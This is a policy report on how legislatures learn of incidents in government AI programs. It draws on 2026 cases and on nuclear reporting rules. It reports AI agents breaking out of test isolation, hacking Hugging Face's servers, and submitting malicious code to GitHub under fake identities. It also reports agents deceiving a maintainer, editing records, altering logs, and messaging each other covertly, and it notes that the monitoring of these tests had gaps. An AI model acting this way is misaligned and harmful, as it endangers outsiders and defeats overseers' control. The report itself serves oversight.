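# Reporting incidents and anomalies in government AI programs to legislatures

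## Planned milestones and unplanned events

Legislatures supervise government AI programs largely through notices, which are reports or briefings that an agency owes to a committee. An agency owes a milestone notice when a program reaches a point set in advance, such as a model passing a listed capability test, and an incident notice when something unplanned happens, such as a model acting outside its instructions during that same test. The US Congress has put several milestone duties for military AI into law, but most proposed duties to report AI incidents to Congress have not been enacted. In June 2026, as a House subcommittee proposed a reporting program for the Pentagon, the law firm Wiley Rein noted in *New AI Incident Reporting Program Proposed for DOD* (2026) that no federal program existed to monitor AI incidents comprehensively.

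### What sets off a notice

A government laboratory might build a sealed practice network to test whether models can break into computers. If a statute requires it to notify the legislature when any model scores above 80 percent, a score of 85 percent triggers a notice. Drafters could write that rule years in advance because it needs only a named test and a threshold.

Suppose that halfway through the test a practice server fails to load, and the model gets out of the network and breaks into a real company's server instead. Its score may stay the same or even fall. If it falls below 80, the milestone rule requires no notice, even though the legislature would badly want one. To cover the break-in, drafters need wording that applies to events they cannot list.

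Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, disclosed a milder case in October 2026. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes how a model under test was asked to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted it there. It filed 20 incomplete visa applications over May and August. The department processed none of them and said that its systems were never compromised. This would not have triggered any capability threshold, because filling in a web form is a routine task for current models.

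Thresholds set in advance take several forms. One is a quantity. LegisLetter's *S. 2938* summarizes a 2025 Senate bill for an Energy Department testing program that would cover any system trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Another is an administrative step. Section 1533 of the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA) for fiscal year 2026, the annual US defense policy law, requires the Pentagon to brief the congressional defense committees within 30 days of completing each of four activities. AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1533 ("Artificial intelligence model assessment and oversight")* (2025) lists the activities as setting up an assessment team, designating lead organizations for AI applications, finishing an assessment framework, and assessing all major AI systems. The deadlines for completing them run from June 2026 to January 2028.

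A deliberate decision can also trigger a report. Under section 1061 of the same law, the Pentagon must tell the committees within 30 days of waiving Directive 3000.09, its internal safeguards for developing autonomous weapons (Toh, 2025, *The Good, Bad and Really Weird AI Provisions*).

Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026*, a U.S. Senate bill, would require notice of both planned milestones and unplanned events. The Secretary of Defense would notify the Armed Services Committees at least 15 days before the first operational deployment of a category of high-consequence AI, such as AI that supports lethal targeting. The Secretary would also notify them within 7 days after a contractor reports an incident or the department discovers one.

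An agency knows when it plans to deploy a system, so it can report beforehand, but it cannot give 15 days' warning of an accident. The reporting clock for an incident (the deadline and the moment from which it runs) therefore has to start afterwards, usually at discovery, when someone in the program first has reason to think an event occurred.

### Incident, near miss and anomaly

An incident is an unplanned event that caused harm or crossed a limit set for the system. The visa applications did little harm, but they count as an incident because the model had left the practice environment in which its task belonged. Federal guidance that three US agencies published in October 2026 is similar. By Hoefer's account, it defines a "super intelligence control incident" ("super intelligence" is the Trump administration's preferred term for AI) as significant uninstructed action by an AI agent that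 compromises the controls its operator put in place. The event counts whether or not it affects anyone outside the developer.

A near miss is an event that caused no serious harm but could have under slightly different conditions. For example, an engineer at the imaginary laboratory might happen to unplug the outside connection an hour before the model tried to use it, so that the limit held only by luck. The federal guidance defines a control near-miss as an event that stopped short of an incident but created a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of one. Hoefer argues for collecting reports of near misses because they can show what nearly fails repeatedly, rather than what failed once in an accident.

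An anomaly is any result or behavior the program did not expect, whether or not it is dangerous. Examples include a model scoring 85 when its testers expected 40, or spending an hour reading the files that configure its own test. Many anomalies will turn out to be software bugs, but they matter because they are often the only evidence available at first, as when an engineer sees odd traffic in a log and cannot yet tell whether the model escaped.

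A jump in capability belongs in a milestone notice if somebody anticipated and listed it, and in an incident notice if it surprises the people running the program. The Gillibrand bill's list of reportable incidents, for example, includes a "materially increased capability for cyber offense" that the contractor had not previously disclosed.

### Fully notified and still surprised

If the Pentagon gives all four section 1533 briefings on time, it will have fully met its duty under that section. The committees will know that the team exists, who leads on which applications, that the framework is finished and that the assessments are complete. But section 1533 would not require anyone to tell them if a model corrupted a supply database between the second and third briefings.

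The law's coverage makes this worse. Its definition of a "major" AI system requires at least 500 users a year within the department and excludes systems used solely for research, development, testing or evaluation. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026) argue in *The NDAA* that the definition may therefore exclude the department's own most advanced AI work, where the stakes could be highest and monitoring hardest. For example, unexpected behavior is likely in a new model being tested with 40 users, but the assessments covered by the fourth briefing would not include that model.

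Milestone notices still have the advantage that a committee can tell when one is missing. It knows that the framework is due by June 2027, and it can call to ask if no briefing follows. Incidents have no due date, so a lack of reports may mean either that there was nothing to report or that the reporting system is broken.

Even incident legislation can depend on thresholds. Representative Nathaniel Moran's draft AI incident reporting bill would require companies to report dangerous events, but the Commerce Secretary would first set "capability or other thresholds" for the models the bill covers (U.S. House, 2026). The bill would not require companies to report strange behavior in models below those thresholds.

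### The path of a report

A legislature learns of an unplanned event in four steps. Someone notices the event, someone categorizes it by deciding whether it is reportable and how serious it is, the executive hears of it, and then the legislature does. If any step fails, the later steps don't happen.

Detecting an incident can take longer than all the later steps of reporting it. In another of the episodes that Anthropic disclosed, a model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July 2026. Anthropic detected it in late September and notified the department in early October, and the police criticized the delay of roughly two months. If the model had been under a Pentagon contract and the Gillibrand bill had been in force, the company would have had 7 days from discovery to report concerning behavior, and the Pentagon would have had another 7 to tell Congress. Even if both had met their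 deadlines, Congress would have heard more than two months after the tip.

A reporting system based on categories can miss an event when no category fits it or when the person who saw it judges it too small. Slides from NIST, the US standards institute, propose two categories of AI incident: attacks on an AI system, and harm from an AI system's misuse or malfunction. As worded, the second category would exclude a malfunction that caused no harm. Under the Gillibrand bill, the reporting deadline for concerning behavior is counted from when a contractor discovers something that Pentagon guidance specifies or that "a reasonable person would deem likely to be material". If a company lawyer sincerely thinks the event is immaterial, the company will not start counting.

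The third link requires someone in government who can receive the report and understand it. *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026) describes findings by the Government Accountability Office, Congress's audit agency. The Pentagon's responsible-AI office had filled 3 of its 10 authorized posts as of February 2026, and 29 of the 64 efforts in the department's responsible-AI plan remained incomplete in April. Its working council did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. An office this understaffed is poorly placed to handle incident reports, though the findings don't prove that any report went missing.

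Reports can also be informal and leave little record. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) describes a request that officials at the Commerce Department's AI testing center report informally to a White House office. An informal report may reach the right people faster, but it may also leave a legislative committee with no document to request later.

In October 2026 the White House moved to strengthen this link. *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) first reported that the administration would require AI companies to report incidents. The requirement came from a new task force, the Super Intelligence Force, whose statement specified no penalties or means of enforcement, according to *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure* (Aydogan, 2026). *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan,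 2026) reports that Emil Michael, an under secretary at the Pentagon, will build the system through which companies warn the government of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks (tricks that get a model past its safeguards).

Even if all of that works, Congress may not be informed, because collecting reports inside the executive branch creates no duty to forward them. Officials also have ordinary reasons to wait, such as an unfinished investigation or a program budget pending before the committee that would receive the news. The Moran bill would close part of this gap. According to PYMNTS, a trade news site, it would require companies to tell the Commerce Department within seven days of discovering certain dangerous incidents, and Commerce to tell Congress within 48 hours in the most serious cases.

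### Which programs count

A government AI program is AI development, testing or use that a state runs or pays for, including work by its contractors. Anthropic's visa applications fall outside this definition because the company was running its own test, even though the applications reached a government website. They would count if the State Department had hired Anthropic to run the test.

Military use of commercial models is probably the fastest-growing part of government AI use. *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight* (Vincent, 2026) describes contracts in 2025 with four leading AI companies, each worth up to $200 million, followed by GenAI.mil, a generative AI tool for millions of service members, civilian employees and contractors. In May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements with eight companies, including OpenAI, Google and Microsoft, to put their AI on its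 classified networks. Intelligence agencies are also moving toward commercial models. The Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) lists a section on the use of publicly available models in classified settings.

State testing institutes count as government AI programs even when the models they test belong to private companies. Britain has the AI Security Institute, where one of the incidents of July 2026 took place. The United States has the Commerce Department's testing center, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026) describes it as tiny, without a permanent leader, and no longer publishing its research. When a center stops publishing, the legislature loses a public record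 it could use to check what officials tell it.

The US Energy Department's national laboratories run some of the world's fastest supercomputers. In November 2025, President Trump launched the Genesis Mission by executive order, directing the department to build an AI platform for scientific research that uses these supercomputers. A House draft bill would add testbeds for AI security, with federal laboratories as partners, according to Cybersecurity Dive.

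Contractors operate 16 of the 17 national laboratories, so the person who notices an anomaly there usually works for a company or a university. The military also relies on contractors for some of its AI. The Army analyzes satellite images and drone footage with the Maven Smart System, but Toh points out that the software company Palantir owns the system and licenses it to the Army. If Maven behaves unexpectedly, Palantir's engineers may well know first, and the Army's right to be told depends largely on the contract. The Gillibrand bill would therefore require an incident reporting clause in Pentagon contracts for advanced AI models.

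### How committees receive secrets

Much of this work is classified, so a notice often has to go to an oversight committee, a legislative committee that supervises the program and, where necessary, is cleared to see its secrets. In the United States, members of Congress have access through their office and need no security clearance, but their staff do. The House and Senate intelligence committees receive the most sensitive material, and the National Security Act requires intelligence chiefs to keep them "fully and currently informed", including about significant intelligence failures. Military programs report mainly to the Armed Services Committees. A written notice is commonly an unclassified letter with a classified annex, the format that section 1061 allows for weapon waivers. Members read the annex in a secure room or hear officials in closed session.

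Britain relies on the Intelligence and Security Committee of Parliament, which has nine members from both Houses and works under the Justice and Security Act 2013. The Prime Minister nominates the members and Parliament appoints them. The committee can require information from MI5, MI6 and GCHQ, though ministers may withhold some of it, and the Prime Minister can keep passages out of its published reports. It can oversee other parts of government only if an agreement with the Prime Minister lists them. The AI Security Institute belongs to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which an ordinary Commons select committee scrutinises. That committee can call for papers and take evidence in private, but it has no statutory channel for secret material. Unless the agreement covers the institute, it is not settled which parliamentary committee would receive a report of a classified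 incident there.

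## Two AI incidents of July 2026 and how they came to light

In July 2026, the AI Security Institute (AISI) had an unclassified incident while testing AI agents, which are models set up to work through a task over many steps without human help. Agents tried to plant malicious code in a real software project and deceive its maintainer. A week before AISI discovered this, OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, had disclosed that agents in one of its own tests had broken into the servers of another company, Hugging Face.

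Only the first incident happened in a government AI program. But OpenAI's case better shows how long an organization can have evidence of an incident without recognizing it, because the company later published a dated account of the warnings it had received and overlooked.

### The institute's test

The institute gave its agents a hacking exercise in which they had to find a protected piece of data inside a simulated computer network. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) explains that staff wanted to compare a new simulated network with an older one, so they tested seven models on the two, for a total of 122 runs. They left two safeguards off on purpose. The agents could reach the open internet, partly so they could download tools, and the developers' filters against cyber misuse were off. Both choices were common in tests of this kind, which try to measure the most a model can do.

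In the most serious case, an agent submitted malicious code to a project on GitHub, a website where programmers share software. It then created fake identities and used them to press a maintainer to accept the code. When someone challenged the submission in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. It also sent messages and files to real people to get them to run malicious code. One agent left behind accounts and instructions that later agents in the same test found and used.

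The maintainer refused the code, and the institute found no resulting harm in the real world, but it said that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided, through human vigilance rather than any technical barrier. Nobody had told the agents to stay off the internet or leave real people alone, because staff had not thought that models with safety training needed such instructions. A rule that covered only breaches of written instructions might therefore have missed the whole episode.

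AISI counted 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 runs. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) puts the number of Mythos 5 runs affected at nine. The rates per model follow from these figures:

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Share of runs | Actions |
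|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% | 0 |
| All models | 122 | 10 | 8% | 19 |

The share of runs is a better measure than the number of actions, because most of the 19 actions came from one agent's sustained effort. Even the runs were not fully independent, since some agents used what earlier ones had left. In some runs, a mistake in the task prompt led the agent to conclude that it could not solve the exercise without going outside it. The institute saw the same behavior in runs without that mistake, so the mistake only partly explains it. The gap between the two models is large, but one run in 35 is too little to give a firm rate for Sol. Neither figure would apply to ordinary use, where the filters are on.

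### Three days to notice, one hour to stop

The unsanctioned actions took place between July 25 and July 28. On the morning of July 28, the institute's security team received an alert about unusual data leaving one of the testing systems. Within minutes, the testers began reading the agent's activity, found the malicious submission and declared a security incident. Within an hour of the alert, they had ended every run and isolated the machines. Over the following days, they reviewed all 122 runs with automated scanning and expert reading, and arrived at the count of 19.

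The response was fast once someone looked, but by then the activity may have been going on for three days. The alert came from general security monitoring, and there was no live monitoring of the test itself. AISI acknowledged that purpose-built monitoring could have flagged or blocked the behavior sooner. Ciaran Martin, the founding head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, was blunter in Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*: "You just don't test without monitoring." AISI also acknowledged that it had accepted the risk of open internet access with earlier models and had not reconsidered quickly enough as models improved.

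Detection also depended partly on luck. The way one agent routed its traffic triggered the alert, and an agent that misbehaved over an ordinary connection might not have set it off.

At least one outsider noticed something wrong before the institute stopped the test, because the agent was still running and reacted to the public challenge on GitHub. That person could see that the code was suspicious but had no obvious way to know that it came from a British government test, or whom to tell.

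The institute published its account on August 4, a week after discovery. It had first told GitHub, and the two worked together to notify the users the agent had contacted. The institute could not yet say when the agent had understood that it was acting in the real world.

*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) gave a fuller answer on October 23, 87 days after discovery. The researchers recreated the test in simulation for the institute. Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was targeting were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, if the researchers asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. Models from other developers behaved similarly, though the problem was most pronounced in Mythos 5.

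Järviniemi and colleagues advise evaluators to treat such behavior as important evidence of a fault in the model, even if the model took its targets to be fictional. Testers might otherwise classify the event as a quirk of the test.

By October the institute had also changed its practice. AISI (2026) described extensive work on security, isolation and monitoring since the summer, and Anthropic noted that open internet access was no longer standard in the institute's cyber tests.

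### When ministers and Parliament heard

The institute's staff could have told a minister on the day of the alert, and it would be surprising if ministers had first read about the incident in a blog post, but no public record found so far shows when they learned of it. In its August account, the institute named GitHub, the affected users and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, among those it had contacted or meant to work with. Neither that account nor *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing* (Dunton, 2026), a report for civil service readers published two days later, mentioned ministers or Parliament.

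The earliest notice to Parliament on record is a written statement that Kanishka Narayan, the minister for AI, made on September 7, and that the government also made in the House of Lords. That was 41 days after discovery and 34 days after the institute told the public. Parliament does not normally sit in August, which probably explains much of the delay, although a minister can write to a committee chair at any time of year.

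Narayan (2026), in *Artificial intelligence update*, discussed the institute's incident alongside those that OpenAI and Anthropic had reported. The minister told members that the institute had stopped the relevant work, investigated, published its results and begun to tighten its controls. The minister also said that existing good practice and comprehensive monitoring would almost certainly have prevented all of these incidents, including the institute's. But Narayan gave no dates, named no models and did not say how many actions or runs were involved. Members who wanted those facts had to find them in the institute's report.

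Three days before the statement, Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, wrote to Narayan to ask what reporting requirements applied to AI incidents and whether the minister thought them adequate (House of Commons, *AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026). Onwurah's questions were about OpenAI and Hugging Face. The letter did not mention the incident at the institute, which was a month old and already public. The committee may have known about it and had other priorities, but a notice addressed to the committee would have been harder to pass over than a post on the institute's website.

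### OpenAI's warnings before the break-in

OpenAI's agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit flaws in software. An unreleased research model caused most of the trouble, and GPT-5.6 Sol caused a smaller share. The agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access. Some of the tasks may have been impossible. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any of the company's models. Agents stuck on those tasks looked for the answers elsewhere, and Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, seemed a likely place to find them.

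The technical report that OpenAI published on August 26 allows a side-by-side timeline:

| Date (2026) | What the agents did | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | Left each other messages on an internal server and reached the internet without permission | An internal team observed an agent doing this |
| June 26–27 | Took administrator control of the server | A monitoring tool raised an alert, and on-call staff let the test continue |
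| July 4–7 | Overloaded the server until it failed | Responders found the compromise, made repairs and restarted cyber tests |
| July 8–9 | Regained internet access and broke further out of their isolated machines | No response |
| July 11–13 | Broke into Hugging Face's production systems | No response |
| July 19 | Took administrator control of a research cluster at OpenAI | A new alert led to an investigation, and staff began stopping the test |
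| July 20–21 | None reported | Linked the activity to Hugging Face, told the company, then told the public |

The alert of June 27 is the most instructive entry. The responders correctly traced the activity to ExploitGym and saw that agents were using the server both as a message board and as a way into the wider network. They then advised that the run did not need to stop. OpenAI had noticed the event but miscategorized it.

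The next failure was in the company's internal communication. On July 5, responders took the server offline after finding that agents had administrator control of it. According to OpenAI, the leaders handling that response did not know about the message board or grasp its significance, even though one team had seen agents use it in May and the on-call staff had described it in June. They treated the event as a security flaw, which they repaired and reported to the software's developer. Cyber tests resumed on July 7, and agents were back on the internet the next day.

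Between July 11 and July 13, agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, obtained credentials and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face's staff and security tools detected the intrusion. The company announced it on July 16 and said it had told law enforcement. It did not know who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. On July 17 OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer to ask whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data.

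OpenAI discovered its part in the breach while investigating a July 19 alert about unusual activity inside its own research systems. At first, nothing tied the alert to Hugging Face. On July 20, investigators found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored outside the company. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials in response to the break-in. OpenAI publicly disclosed its part the next day.

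How quickly OpenAI disclosed the incident depends on which of these dates counts as discovery. If it is July 19, the company disclosed within two days. But by June 27 at the latest, staff had reason to think an event had occurred, and disclosure came 24 days after that. A seven-day reporting deadline, like those in the Gillibrand and Moran bills, would have expired on July 4 if counted from June 27. That was a week before the agents entered Hugging Face's production systems. If the count had started on July 19, the deadline would have expired after the damage was done. An earlier report might not have prevented anything, since whoever received it could have agreed with the on-call staff. OpenAI conceded that, in hindsight, some early signals could have triggered a faster response.

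The first public account was also incomplete. OpenAI (2026) disclosed the break-in at Hugging Face on July 21 but did not mention the alerts of June 27 and July 5. A week later it added that agents had used four accounts on four other services. The scale became clear only in late August, when outside investigators found that about 700 agents had attacked Hugging Face and about 1,200 had exchanged messages. Earlier accounts had suggested one or two agents, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026).

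Those investigators, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), spent a total of six days at OpenAI's offices on behalf of METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety research group. Their inquiry, published as *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, covered June 26 to July 13, so the public depends mainly on OpenAI's own account of the warnings in May and the later takeover of the company's own cluster.

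### How Congress learned of it

OpenAI disclosed the incident publicly, and members of Congress seem to have learned of it along with everyone else. In a letter dated July 31, the two leaders of the House Homeland Security Committee's subcommittee on cybersecurity, Republican Andy Ogles and Democrat Delia Ramirez, asked OpenAI for a briefing (House Homeland Security Committee Democrats, 2026). Their footnotes cite OpenAI's blog post and articles in WIRED, Reuters and Business Insider. They may have had private information that they did not cite, but they were still asking for a briefing ten days after the disclosure, so it is unlikely that anyone had briefed the subcommittee properly. Also on July 31, the advocacy group Public Citizen's *An Open Letter to Members of the United States Congress* (2026) called for a congressional investigation.

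A longer U.S. House of Representatives (2026) letter followed on August 10. Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, and 28 other members sent OpenAI 23 questions. They asked when the agents had reached the internet, when and how OpenAI had first learned of the incident, and whether it had told law enforcement or any government agency. They also asked how often in the past year a model used inside the company had acted outside its authorized limits, and how many of those events the company had disclosed to anyone. A working system of incident notices would already have supplied most of these facts.

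The members of Congress also raised the two actions that GPT-5.6 Sol, an American company's model, had taken outside a test in Britain. The British government's AI Security Institute had made them public in a report six days earlier.

OpenAI answered on August 31, a week after the members' deadline of August 24. Casar (2026) called the reply insufficient two days later. OpenAI had pointed to a conference talk, its blog post and the technical reports, all already public, and had not released the logs that the members wanted. When asked whether it had informed any government agency, OpenAI named none, which leaves it unclear whether it had informed one.

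The public reports allowed Casar to press harder in September than in August. The new letter cited the alerts of June 27 and July 5 and said that OpenAI had let evaluations continue after each one. OpenAI's report supports this for June 27 but says that tests resumed after July 5 only once the company had made repairs. Casar also noted that investigators had found agents faking records of their actions and trying to alter logs, and that no agent had alerted a human. Even logs released in full might therefore have needed checking against other evidence.

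Casar set a new deadline of September 15. Individual members can write to a company with questions, but a committee has to issue a subpoena to force it to answer.

### Who noticed first, and what was voluntary

The institute found its own incident within three days of its start. OpenAI staff saw the early signs of theirs, but it was the victim, Hugging Face, that caught the break-in. The alert that OpenAI finally acted on came 11 days after the agents returned to the internet on July 8 and 54 days after their first unauthorized access in May. The institute then took a week to publish. OpenAI took two days, but Hugging Face had already made the breach public.

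In both cases, security tools detected the incident through unusual network activity, which they would look for in any intruder. OpenAI had a system that reviews the conduct of agents in its commercial products, but it was not running during these tests. When the company later ran the system on a sample of the records, it flagged many of the dangerous actions.

Neither organization cited a legal duty when it went public, although state AI laws may have imposed one on OpenAI. Both presented disclosure as a way to help others learn. The institute's decision looks more voluntary, since it had found no real-world harm and nobody had publicly connected it to the code on GitHub. It was harder for OpenAI to stay silent because Hugging Face, whose investigators already had evidence pointing to OpenAI's systems, had gone to law enforcement.

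The compromise OpenAI found on July 5 is a better guide to what a legislature might miss. It happened on the company's own server, and the only outsider OpenAI reported telling at the time was the software's developer, which needed to know about the flaw. The public learned the details seven weeks later, and only because a second, worse event had prompted an investigation. An incident on a sealed government network would usually be similar, with no outsider such as a GitHub maintainer or Hugging Face to object or call the police.

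## Defining a reportable event, including ones nobody foresaw

If AI agents in a government laboratory took over an internal server, as OpenAI's agents did in June 2026, the legislature might never hear of it unless a rule required a report. Such a rule needs a trigger, the wording that defines which events must be reported. Drafters can list events by name, set a threshold of harm, cover any breach of a system's authorized limits, or cover any departure from what the program predicted. Most laws combine two or more of these.

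### Four ways to write the trigger

A list of reportable events is the easiest trigger to apply, because an engineer can quickly check an event against it. Representative Moran's bill, introduced on June 25 as the *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026), partly uses a list. According to PYMNTS, one of its categories is a model attempting to evade human oversight. But a list covers only the events its drafters imagined. Someone writing one in 2024 would probably have included the theft of a model and help with biological weapons, but would have been much less likely to think of agents leaving each other messages on a server or a model filing visa applications. Drafters can add each new kind of event after it first occurs, but nobody will have been required to report that first case.

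If programs must report only events that cause a set level of harm, such as a death or a financial loss above a fixed sum, legislators will receive few reports and will need no technical knowledge to see why they matter. But every report will arrive after the damage, and near misses will go unreported. The British institute's incident of July 2026, for example, would not have been reported, because the maintainer refused the malicious code. Damage from a computer break-in is also hard to estimate in the first days. The level of harm is a better basis for deciding how fast a program should report than whether it should report.

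A trigger based on authorized limits covers any event in which a system exceeds the access or actions it is allowed. That includes harmless breaches, and it can include events the legislature never thought of, because each program sets limits to suit its own systems. OpenAI's agents first broke such a limit in late May, about six weeks before they entered Hugging Face's servers. The trigger doesn't work where nobody has set a limit. The British institute, for example, had never told its agents to leave real people alone. A program can also set loose limits to keep its incident count low, and the Pentagon has some reason to. In a January 2026 strategy memo quoted by Basumallik and colleagues, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth held that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment".

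Under a prediction-based trigger, the program writes down what it expects and reports when the prediction is wrong. Of the four triggers, only this one reliably covers a surprise that breaks no rule and hurts nobody, such as a model that is suddenly far better at something than its testers expected. The drawbacks are extra paperwork before each test and many reports of trivial surprises.

| Trigger | Agents reach the internet without permission | Agents break into Hugging Face | Model scores 85 where testers expected 40 |
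|---|---|---|---|
| List of named events | Only if listed | Only if listed | Only if listed |
| Threshold of harm | No | Depends on the threshold | No |
| Breach of limits | Yes | Yes | No |
| Departure from prediction | Yes, if the plan assumed they could not | Yes, on the same condition | Yes, if testers wrote down 40 |

For a government AI program, a breach of limits is probably the best main trigger for a report. A second trigger, departure from prediction, would cover surprises within the limits. A list of example events is still useful for settling easy cases quickly.

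### Two nuclear rules for a doubtful safety case

A safety case is a written argument, with supporting evidence, that something is safe enough to operate. Two US nuclear rules require operators to report when this argument may be wrong, even if nothing has leaked, burned or broken.

The first is in 10 CFR Part 830, which governs the Energy Department's nuclear facilities. The contractor that runs a facility writes a "documented safety analysis", which describes the conditions under which the facility may operate, its safe boundaries and the controls on its hazards. The analysis should be "bounding", meaning the worst accident it considers is at least as bad as any that could happen. A "potential inadequacy of the safety analysis" exists when the contractor has reason to think the analysis may not be bounding or may be otherwise inadequate.

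Suppose the analysis assumes that a storeroom never holds more than 50 kilograms of solvent, and an inspector finds 80. There has been no fire. But the worst fire in the analysis was a 50-kilogram fire, so nobody knows whether the sprinklers and walls could contain the one that is now possible. The contractor must then do four things:

1. Put the facility in a safe condition, or keep it in one, until someone has evaluated the situation.
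2. Notify the Energy Department.
3. Determine whether the discrepancy is an "unreviewed safety question", and promptly tell the department the answer.
4. Send the department the safety evaluation before lifting any restrictions imposed in the first step.

An unreviewed safety question exists if an accident already analyzed could become more likely or have worse consequences, a different type of accident could become possible, a margin of safety could shrink, or the analysis itself may be inadequate. The contractor must notify the department before it has answered the question. Part 830 doesn't specify how many hours the contractor has to give that notice. The deadlines are in the department's separate occurrence reporting system.

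Commercial power reactors have a different regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. Its rule 10 CFR 50.72 has long required a reactor's operator to notify the commission within eight hours if the plant is in "an unanalyzed condition that significantly degrades plant safety". A companion rule, 10 CFR 50.73, requires a written report within 60 days of discovery. One example in the commission's guidance is a missing fire barrier between two sets of equipment, each meant to be able to shut the reactor down if the other fails. The plant's analysis assumes that one fire cannot destroy both sets, but without the barrier it might.

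The NRC's trigger is harder to meet than the Energy Department's. A department contractor must report that its analysis *may* be inadequate, while a reactor operator must report a condition only if it exists and significantly reduces safety. The commission's guidance excludes minor variations in individual readings and problems with single pieces of equipment. The commission also used to require reports of any condition outside a plant's design basis, the conditions its designers planned for. It dropped the requirement in 2000 because many of the reports had little bearing on safety. Copying these rules for AI would likely produce many such reports too, since AI systems surprise their operators far more often than reactors do.

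The Energy Department's rule might have changed what happened at OpenAI on June 27, when on-call staff let the test continue. The test's safety depended on the agents being unable to reach the wider network. Under a rule like Part 830, the staff would have had to make the test safe first, tell someone outside the team, and submit an evaluation before resuming. They might still have misjudged the danger, but someone else would have had a chance to disagree.

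### What an AI program would have to write down

Both nuclear rules depend on a document that exists before the surprise. Few AI tests have one as detailed as a reactor's safety analysis, and a program that replaces its models every few months could not keep one current. A few pages for each series of tests would be enough for a reporting rule, if they covered four things:

- the setup, including the model version, its tools, its network access and any safeguards that testers have switched off
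- the expected result of each test, as a range
- the assumptions that keep the test safe, such as "the agents cannot get past the proxy server" or "no agent can contact a real person"
- the worst outcome that the testers considered, and the controls meant to contain it

The safety assumptions matter most. Many are claims about what a model cannot do, and these go out of date as models improve. OpenAI's agents got out by exploiting a previously unknown software flaw, as Covino, Mittelsteadt and O'Brien note in *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident*, a memo from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank. A written assumption that the models could not find such a flaw would have given reviewers something to question each time a stronger model arrived. The same goes for the British institute's assumption that open internet access was an acceptable risk.

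Comparing test scores with the expected results would reveal a sudden jump in capability. Suppose the imaginary laboratory's milestone rule requires a notice at a score of 80. Its testers predict a score between 30 and 50, and the model scores 70. The rule requires no notice, but a score 20 points above the predicted range is a reason to doubt the testers' assumptions about the model, including that it could not break out. A score far below the range is also worth checking, because the test may be broken or the model may be deliberately underperforming.

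A jump in a skill that nobody tested is harder to catch. If the model turns out to be good at disabling the laboratory's monitoring software, there may be no predicted score to compare with. The Energy Department's wording would help because it covers a possible accident "of a different type" from any already evaluated. An AI rule could likewise cover any capability that the safety case does not address and could defeat one of its controls. Someone would still have to notice the capability.

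Programs could defeat a prediction rule by writing ranges so wide, such as 0 to 100, that no result could fall outside them. The remedy is to fix the ranges before testing, show them to an outside reviewer, and check them over time. If a program says it is 90 percent confident in each range, about one result in ten should fall outside, and the ranges are too wide if none ever does.

The same arithmetic shows why a legislature should not receive every surprise. If a program predicts a 90 percent range for each of 200 tests, about 20 results will fall outside their ranges even if the predictions are perfectly calibrated, and most of those will mean nothing. The program should log all 20 and report those that cast doubt on a safety assumption, much as the NRC asks for reports only of conditions that significantly reduce safety.

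The Pentagon could include such a document in its AI assessment framework. Basumallik and colleagues list the framework's required contents, including performance standards, testing procedures and development documentation. The list does not include predictions, but the department could add them without a new law.

### Section 1501 of the House defense bill

Congress has come closest to defining a reportable event for military AI in H.R. 8800, the House version of the defense policy bill. Section 1501 of the House Armed Services Committee's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*, in the subcommittee draft of May 2026, would require the Secretary of Defense to set up one department-wide program for reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities. The program would cover more than the section 1533 assessments do, because it would include development, testing and procurement as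 well as operational use.

A "covered AI incident" is an event in which an AI system does any of the following:

- (A) causes unintended operational, safety or security harm
- (B) operates outside approved safety, legal or mission guardrails
- (C) materially degrades mission performance or reliability, in the real world or in a realistic operational setting
- (D) operates in a way that, under reasonably foreseeable circumstances, could have caused significant unintended harm

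Limb A covers any unintended harm, however small. Limb B covers breaches of limits, but only if someone has already approved those limits. Limb D covers near misses, so the British institute's incident would probably have qualified even without written limits.

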